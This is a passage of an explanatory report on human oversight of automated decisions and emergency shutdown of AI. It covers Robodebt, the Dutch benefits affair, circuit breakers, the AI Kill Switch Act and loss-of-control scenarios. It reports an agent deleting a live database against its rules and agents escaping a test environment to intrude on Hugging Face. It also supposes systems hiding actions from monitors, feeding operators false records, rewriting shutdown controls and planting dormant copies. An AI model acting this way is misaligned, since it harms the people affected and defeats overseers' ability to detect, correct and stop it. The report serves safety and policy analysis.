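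By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It began refunds in 2020. A court settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million, and in September 2025, ten years after the pilot, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The refunds returned people's money but did not undo the harm done while they were without it. Some had borrowed to pay, and others had spent years dealing with debt collectors. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The agency could in principle have cancelled any single debt in minutes, but it took so long to act that the harm became irreversible.

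### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority had people review individual cases. It paid parents childcare benefits in advance and later checked whether they had been entitled to them. From 2013, a self-learning program scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, using whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its inputs, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The score therefore gave them a reason to be suspicious but didn't help them recognise a false alarm.

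The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare costs could have to repay the full €10,000. The authority treated many parents as fraudsters over small errors and often refused them a payment plan. So even an official who recognized that a mistake was minor might not have prevented a ruinous repayment demand. Removing the program would have changed which parents came under suspicion, but the authority would have treated them just as harshly.

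Parents could go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. In 2017, the national ombudsman had called for compensation for several hundred families. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025, it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still working through claims.

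Parents had meanwhile lost homes, jobs and marriages, and authorities had taken more than 1,000 children from affected families into care. The national statistics office later found that these families were no more likely to face child protection measures than similar families outside the affair, so many of the placements might have happened anyway. But if the debts contributed to any of them, a €30,000 payment can't undo the years that parents and children spent apart.

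### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws often make such problems worse by relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 does. Others require an official to have the final say, or require the official's involvement to be "meaningful", for example through explanations and training.

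Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice from the software, and when they do overrule it, the software was often right. Explanations of the software's advice don't reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong answer more. An agency can also satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who doesn't change any of them.

The second objection is that the policies let an agency make an algorithm seem acceptable when it is too inaccurate or biased to run alone. The agency can promise that an official will check each result instead of fixing the algorithm. If something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision is the obvious person to blame, even though someone more senior chose the algorithm.

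The first objection fits Toronto's experience in 2022, when the city used a program to predict unsafe bacteria levels at its beaches and officials never overrode it. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). Supporters of human oversight have noticed the second problem too. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

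Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to show evidence that they could do the job. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but institutions can also fail. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 but didn't challenge the legality of income averaging, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The Dutch courts were independent and had full authority, yet they upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years.

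Some evidence also suggests that reviewers can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for doubting a score, while the Dutch officials had far less information.

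Green's argument is therefore strongest where reviewers see little besides the software's answer. It doesn't show that human review is useless, and Green would allow such review where an agency has tested it.

### Letting affected people challenge a decision

Another reply to Green is to rely less on the official and more on the person affected. Parts of the GDPR and the Minnesota law provide contestability, the right of affected people to find out about a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. The person affected often knows facts that no reviewer has, and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. An Australian who had kept their payslips could show that the averaged income was wrong, even though an official checking the arithmetic would have found no error.

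To challenge a decision, people need to know how it was made. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had, must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

But appeals correct only the decisions that people challenge. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 20,000 wrong. If one in 20 of the people wronged appeals, and four in five of those win, the agency corrects 800 decisions and leaves 19,200 in place. The 800 successful appeals are more valuable as evidence that the method is faulty than as individual corrections. Carney's rulings could have been such evidence in 2017, but nobody with the power to stop Robodebt treated them that way. A right to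 appeal needs someone who counts the successful appeals and can suspend the whole system when there are too many.

### From decisions about people to actions by agents

Some of this law would apply to agents fairly easily. For example, a company's agent might rank 500 job applicants for a recruiter, who interviews the top ten. If the recruiter almost never looks beyond the ranking, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the ranking is the decision for the other 490, so Article 22 may still apply even though the recruiter makes the final selection.

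These duties don't fit most of an agent's actions so well, because searching a database or editing a file isn't a decision about a person. When the mail-order company's agent merges J. Martin's record with his daughter's, the effect is probably too small for Article 22, although both can use the GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. If the agent leaks the whole customer list, no customer has a decision to contest. The company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, but some of the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 went unnoticed for months.

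Whether Article 14 applies also depends on what a system is for. A general coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database isn't on the high-risk list, so the article probably wouldn't have covered that agent even if the article had already applied. The 2026 regulation does mention agentic AI, but under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

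If an agent counts as high-risk, its overseers must be able to reverse its output, but that doesn't always reverse the effects. A recruiter who reverses a rejection can still hire the applicant if the job is open, but not if someone else has already started in it. A stop button also doesn't help much against an action that takes nine seconds. The article lets providers adapt oversight to the system's risks and autonomy, so it could support limits on an agent's permissions as well as a stop button, though whether it does will depend heavily on the standards.

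An agent's work can also be hard to contest because the harm may come from a long series of steps. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log only provides evidence, and that accountability also requires someone who can question the action and demand a correction. A person affected by someone else's agent may need to know which action involved them, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to get the result corrected. Of the 63 public documents on agents that they reviewed, only six clearly described where a person or policy could stop the agent, and only four made clear whether the check on its work was independent.

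These duties also assume that the software may make mistakes but won't deceive anyone. Article 14 requires overseers to understand a system's limitations and interpret its output, but a system working against them could behave well whenever it expected someone to look. An appeal has the same weakness, because a person can't challenge an action the agent has hidden.

Green's proposal may suit agents better than a duty to review each decision, because an organisation can apply it to a whole class of actions before permitting them. A company that wanted to let its agent change live databases, with human approval as the safeguard, would first have to measure how many dangerous requests its reviewers stop. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts provides that kind of evidence, and its results would make it hard to justify relying on human approval to protect a database that nobody could restore.

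## Emergency stops: the record in other industries and the proposals for AI

Article 14's stop button is meant for one system at a time. Some politicians in the United States and Britain want a larger emergency shutdown that could halt an AI model with millions of users or switch off the data centre that runs it. Governments have hardly tried such powers on AI, but stock exchanges, chemical plants and armed forces have decades of experience with emergency stops and the alarms that trigger them.

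### Two trading accidents

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Regulators traced this "flash crash" partly to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows share prices. The program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Automated traders were passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

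At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover, and for several minutes some sold for one cent and others for $100,000. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled every trade made at least 60% above or below the share's price just before the plunge, more than 20,000 trades in all.

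The exchanges could cancel the trades because they had records of both sides of each one, their members had accepted rules on obvious errors, and trades took three days to settle. The cancellations still hurt some people. A trader whose purchase was cancelled but whose resale stood had to deliver shares they didn't own. Someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back because the cutoff was 60%, which nobody had known beforehand.

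On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, started using new software that technicians had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, orders meant for the new software accidentally started an old program, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers.

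Knight's automated orders lost it more than $460 million in 2012. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Their rules had allowed them to cancel many of the worst trades in the 2010 flash crash, which also involved automated orders. After that crash, regulators wanted clear thresholds so that traders would know which trades could be cancelled. Most of Knight's trades did not meet those thresholds, so they stood.

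Experience in these and other fields suggests that an emergency stop needs a clear trigger, a safe state to stop in and regular testing. It also helps if some authority can undo what happened before the stop, and can lift the stop if it was a mistake.

### A trigger that people set beforehand

The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically after a sharp price movement. US exchanges also had a circuit breaker for the whole market in 2010, but it required a 10% fall and didn't trigger. The current version stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, without an official having to decide during a panic whether the fall was bad enough.

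A badly chosen trigger can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Because the two limits were so close, investors had reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before the second limit locked them in. On 7 January the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

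Circuit breakers also respond only to what they measure. Knight's orders badly distorted the prices of some stocks without moving the whole market near the limit that would halt trading. An AI company that halts its agents when total activity doubles could likewise miss one agent copying a database.

Some alarms take more judgement to assess than a fall in a share index. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

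Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the warning. So he had evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did when they doubted a faulty risk score. But he said he hadn't been certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on, so his decision is weak evidence that people judge such alarms reliably.

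His doubt makes statistical sense, though. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is one in 100, and the system never misses a real attack. Only about 1% of alarms would then be real. Any alarm for very rare events has this problem, including one meant to detect an AI system escaping control.

When Petrov was unsure, waiting was the safer choice, because his superiors could still act later if new evidence arrived, but nobody could have called back a nuclear strike. An operator who is unsure about an AI service is usually safer stopping it, since it can be started again, unless a hospital or a power company can't work without it while it is off.

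### A safe state, and a stop that still works

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points to industrial safety as a field where emergency shutdown is widespread and standardised. Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, a dedicated computer and devices such as valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, the computer automatically closes the fuel valve. Engineers normally keep this system separate from the computers that run the plant, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. They often choose valves that a spring closes when the power fails, so the plant stops if the safety system loses power.

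A valve that sits open for years can seize without anyone noticing, so engineers test it. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test every T years, the chance that the valve fails when needed is roughly

λ · T / 2

because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one hidden fault every 50 years (λ = 0.02), yearly testing gives a 1% chance of failure and testing every five years gives 5%. An AI company that has written a shutdown procedure but never practised it is in the position of a plant whose T keeps growing. AI companies also change their software far more often than a refinery changes its valves, so an old test soon loses its value.

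Even an emergency stop that works perfectly may leave a system unsafe. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output. The tsunami that followed knocked out power to the cooling systems, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. Whether an AI agent can stop safely depends on its task. It can stop at any point while reading files, but if it stops halfway through moving customer records between databases, it may leave some customers in both and others in neither.

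Industrial systems mostly guard against accidents, but in 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. They could have disabled the protection before causing an accident. Instead, a mistake in their software triggered the shutdown and led to their discovery. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to let the AI system reach and rewrite its shutdown control over the network. The off-switch game examines whether a system would have any reason to leave such a control alone.

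### Slow limits for fast machines

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so anyone who had to understand the problem before acting would have been too late to prevent a large loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it.

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) proposed a way to keep people involved without having them approve every decision. People take the time they need to set limits, and the machine acts within those limits at its own speed. Manheim places this idea between two older ones.

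The stronger of these is a limit that engineers can prove safe. For example, a self-driving car can use any driving policy it has learned if it always keeps far enough behind the car in front. In a simplified version, both cars travel at speed v, the rear car takes r seconds to react and can brake at a rate b, and the front car can brake at a rate B. The safe gap is then

v·r + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

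At 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking rates of 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe following distance is 15 + 90 − 56, or about 49 metres. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the car's software makes decisions. But it does require someone to know the dynamics completely, and nobody can write such a formula for an agent that answers email.

The weaker idea is a fixed rule of thumb, such as a market circuit breaker, which needs no model of the market but guarantees much less. Manheim notes that automated trading still produces failures that circuit breakers don't prevent.

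A dynamic safety envelope adjusts the limits to the circumstances. Manheim's example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An opponent might feed it misleading examples so that it learns to ban innocent people. A second program could watch for sudden changes in the pattern of suspicious accounts, and pause the banning or keep the new data out of training until a person had reviewed the change. That person could take their time and compare the change with data from elsewhere. A regulator or an industry group could set the limits instead of the company running the system.

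The mail-order company could do something similar with its mailing tool. A manager might set a cap of fifty messages a day, raise it to 40,000 for one approved announcement, and have a program lower it again if many messages bounced. This would be a far better use of the manager's attention than fifty approval prompts.

Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind in 2018 and expected one to make AI only marginally safer. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. An agent working against its overseers could change its behaviour too gradually to set off the detector, or do all its damage through actions that look ordinary. For example, a limit of fifty emails a day would tightly restrict spam but wouldn't stop an agent from leaking the customer list in a single email.

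### Where someone could stop an AI system

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which people could intervene, from the hardware and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. That party may not be the company that developed or owns the AI system.

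Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or cut many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all its equipment. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together once someone has found out where it is running and whom to call.

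In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested building chips that stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. This is the same principle as the spring-loaded valve, and it has the same drawback, since a fault in the signal would stop every chip that depended on it. Anyone who could block the signal could also switch off a country's data centres.

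Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange the possible responses as a ladder that ends with the electricity supply. The table gives their steps, who would act and why each might fail, and adds the likely side effects:

| Step | Who acts | What else might stop | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or company using the model | Nothing | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
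| Voluntarily cut network access or cancel credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Other work that uses the same connection or login | The agent has logins nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Every product that relies on it | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | Other customers' systems | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
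| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Other traffic on the same links | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Anything on the same supply without a backup | The facility has backup power, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If companies didn't cooperate, the realistic route would be a court order. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection, and it would also hinder an attempt to shut down an AI system by cutting grid power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a system could run at many sites that are smaller and less visible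 than the one where it was trained.

They think power cuts would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and nobody can shut down its software. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

The steps can also fail together. A capable system might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry out the order, or give its operators false records so that they see no reason to act. Several steps then protect people much less than you would expect from their separate failure rates, as happens when two reviewers miss the same requests.

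### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

Summaries of the bill disagree on whether a company must meet both a revenue test and a computing test or only one. Under the text, it must meet both. The bill defines a "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" has to satisfy all of three requirements:

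- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would therefore not cover a company that earned $2 billion in revenue from a model that cost $60 million in computing, or one that earned $100 million from a $300 million model. It also would not cover a developer's most powerful model if the developer kept it for internal use. The thresholds may change, because the Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

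The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Moving operations this way is the closest the bill comes to a rollback. The bill itself doesn't require companies to practise any of these measures, and the shutdown standards the department would publish would be voluntary.

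The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could issue an order after determining that at least one of these had occurred:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
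- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

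Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. One day at the higher rate is about two weeks' revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one with $50 billion. A very large company might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to switch off its main product.

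### The case for a legal power

A company might not stop a dangerous system unless the law requires it to. Vermeer argues that companies have an incentive to keep their models running, because a company that shuts one down loses business to its competitors. An operator may also hope that an ambiguous warning is a false alarm, and the people selling the model are badly placed to judge whether it is.

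*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) adds a legal reason. The Commerce Department had recently shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities by awkwardly applying an export law. If the government is going to shut down models anyway, a law written for the purpose could set conditions and provide a right of appeal. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argues that companies able to stop their agents will be able to release them faster, just as cars can go fast because they have brakes. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Few people would oppose such a capability in principle, and the poll is little evidence of how many would accept losing a service they use.

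Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, but the bill's wording may exclude that incident. It exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested at the time. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out of that environment. OpenAI could reply that the whole run was a structured test. The published draft is dated 13 July, before either company disclosed the incident, which may explain the gap.

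### Other bills, and a British refusal

The House bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. Feldgoise and colleagues list two later proposals in Congress, a bill from Representative Thomas Kean and the Senate's S. 5417. They also cite an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

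In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Sobel, a Labour MP, argued in a June debate that the country can't call itself sovereign if it can't "pull the plug" on a dangerous system in its own data centres (*Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported the proposal. Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers, but *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British companies would also have to rely less on foreign technology.

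The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It said that blocking models in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the British from a superintelligence built in the United States.

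This is a good answer to the claim that a national switch could stop all dangerous AI, but it doesn't answer Sobel's narrower case, where the harmful system is running in Britain. A switch could be worth having for that case even though it can't stop systems abroad.

The government has since chosen to seek inspection powers rather than a shutdown power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed its own addition to the same bill, which would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refuse. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for an international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. It promises to pass the cyber security bill but doesn't mention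 a shutdown power.

### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

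The House bill specifies who decides, but the three officials involved all serve the same president. A government that can switch off a widely used model could use that power to punish the company that owns it, or to silence a service through which people get their information. The bill requires a "proportionate" response and a report to Congress, and a court can review the order afterwards, but the order has no end date. A market circuit breaker ends automatically after 15 minutes, so nobody has to persuade an official to restart trading. A shutdown order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge extended it would be harder to abuse, and would still cover most of the period when officials know least.

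The bill allows stops ranging from suspending one account to shutting down the whole technology. A broad stop requires much stronger evidence. Suppose an incident would cause $10 billion of harm, and either stopping a whole model or suspending one account would certainly prevent it. If stopping the model costs its customers $500 million, it is worthwhile on average only once the probability of the incident passes 5%. If suspending the account costs $50,000, a probability of one in 200,000 is enough. An operator who has prepared narrow stops can therefore act much earlier than one whose only option is a broad stop.

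The big switch is even more disruptive when other services depend on the systems it shuts down. If hospitals use a model to sort urgent referrals and the model stops at noon, staff have to sort them by hand that afternoon, and the hospital may no longer employ enough people who can. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but it doesn't require hospitals or utilities to keep a fallback. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go much further in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), calling the idea bad policy inspired by science fiction. A switch that could stop air traffic software and hospital systems together would be an attractive target for a hostile state, but their title is hard to defend as a general prediction.

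Under the bill, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, even if there is strong evidence that one is about to happen. The definition of an unintended goal is also so broad that a minor incident might qualify. For example, the PocketOS agent that deleted a live database against its written rules arguably disobeyed instructions in a high-stakes setting. Few people would want the government to shut down a model over that, but the bill's only protection against such a shutdown is the word "proportionate".

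### Copies that no switch reaches

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it. If the company has released it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, it can stop only the copies it runs itself. People who have downloaded the model can keep using it on their own computers and can remove any shutdown feature that exists only in software.

The bill hardly deals with open-weight models. It might not cover a developer that only offered downloads, because that might not count as providing a "hosted service" or similar mechanism. A developer that offered both would have to close its own service, but the downloaded copies would keep running. The department must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but updating them can't undo earlier downloads. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so any review has to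 happen before publication.

The same problem can arise with a closed model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a model to a medium-sized company, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The licence limits what the company may build, but gives the developer no way to stop the adapted agent. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks and shows its owner false records. Ordering the developer to shut down its own service would not affect the agent, even if the developer complied.

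### What a stop leaves behind

When Knight finally stopped its software, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. The stop prevented further trades, but Knight had to close these positions at a loss and needed a rescue from investors within days.

An AI agent can also leave problems behind after it is stopped. If an operator halts one that has been breaking into other companies' systems, the stolen passwords still work until someone changes them, and any programs it planted may keep running. Other agents may still act on messages it sent them. OpenAI stopped its test runs in July 2026, but that did not retrieve the data its agents had already copied from Hugging Face.

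The House bill would help investigators find some of this debris, since a company that receives an order must keep the model's weights and records. Keeping the weights also lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake. But the bill doesn't require anyone to repair the damage or compensate the victims. The company must tell the model's users about the shutdown, but the bill doesn't require it to tell the people whose data an agent took.

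## Scenario studies: catastrophes that review and undo may not prevent

People can usually recover after an emergency stop if they are still in charge and the damage is small enough to repair. In the outcomes that worry AI safety researchers most, at least one of these conditions fails. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the evidence consists of scenarios and arguments.

A scenario can show that a chain of events makes sense, which safeguards would have to fail along the way, and what people would need to prepare, but not how likely the outcome is. Suppose a scenario requires five things to go wrong, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has a probability of about 3%, however convincing it is to read. But dismissing scenarios one at a time can also mislead, because with 20 unrelated scenarios of 3% each, the chance that at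 least one happens is about 46%.

Nobody has measured such probabilities for AI, though parts of some scenarios have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, and some kept working on OpenAI's own network after Hugging Face had cut them off. This makes the early steps of an escape scenario more believable, but it is weak evidence about the later steps, because OpenAI could still stop the test runs once its staff understood what was happening.

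### Degrees of lost control

For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then proposed three degrees of lost control:

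- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

The deletion of PocketOS's database counts as a deviation, the mildest degree on this scale, and the Hugging Face intrusion probably does too. Review and undo therefore have a track record only at that degree. The number of scenarios reflects what people have written about, which may differ from what could happen. Researchers in a small field read one another's work, so 130 publications aren't 130 independent judgements.

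The three degrees don't cover a case in which an AI system permanently takes over the running of the world but leaves people alive. This wouldn't count as a strict loss of control, because humanity would survive, or as a bounded one, because nobody could end it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts scenarios by whether people can recover. In some, regaining control is extremely costly, and in others it is impossible. The impossible cases need not end in extinction, but people are stuck with the outcome indefinitely. No response plan can help by then, so people have to prevent these cases.

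Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by cause. An accidental loss of control can come from AI systems that react to one another too fast for people to follow, much as automated traders did in the 2010 flash crash, or from years of growing dependence. In an adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately undermines the people in charge of it. The proposed responses differ by cause and by severity:

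| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic shutdown, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them |
| Class 1: major limits on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response |
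| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across many countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The cause of an incident matters most when people want to switch things back on. Trading could resume after five seconds in 2010 because the pause had broken up the pattern of orders that was driving prices down. If a hostile system is behind an incident, lifting the restrictions early lets it regain whatever it had lost. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to eliminate the threat before they relax any restriction, and gives the example of a system that has hidden dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices.

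However, an official in the middle of an incident may not know which column of the table applies, and a plan for responding to a hostile system is of little use while everyone still thinks the problem is a software fault. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of the framework, but they accounted for most of the delay in the 2026 incidents.

### How harm becomes irreversible

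A developer can't recall model weights once other people have downloaded them, or once a thief or the model itself has copied them to other computers. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that they all delete it is about one in 23,000. Dangerous knowledge spreads in the same way, and people can't delete what they have learned. Rollback restores what is missing, so it doesn't help when the problem is an extra copy.

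Even here, people may have a limited time to act. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has just escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Stopping it may be feasible on the first day but impossible once it has spread. Hugging Face took about four days to cut off OpenAI's agents, which could be far too long if a system were trying to spread.

Restoring software can't reverse physical harm. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, restoring its control software doesn't put the gas back in the tank. An operator who gives an agent control of dangerous equipment therefore has to rely on limits on what the agent can do and on review before it acts. That review can fail, as most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous.

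A system may also become too expensive to stop. In the earlier example, stopping a model at a cost of $500 million to prevent a $10 billion incident was worthwhile once the probability of the incident passed 5%. If customers came to depend on the model so heavily that stopping it would cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 50%. If stopping it would cost more than $10 billion, the off-switch would still work, but no warning could justify using it because that would do more damage than the incident.

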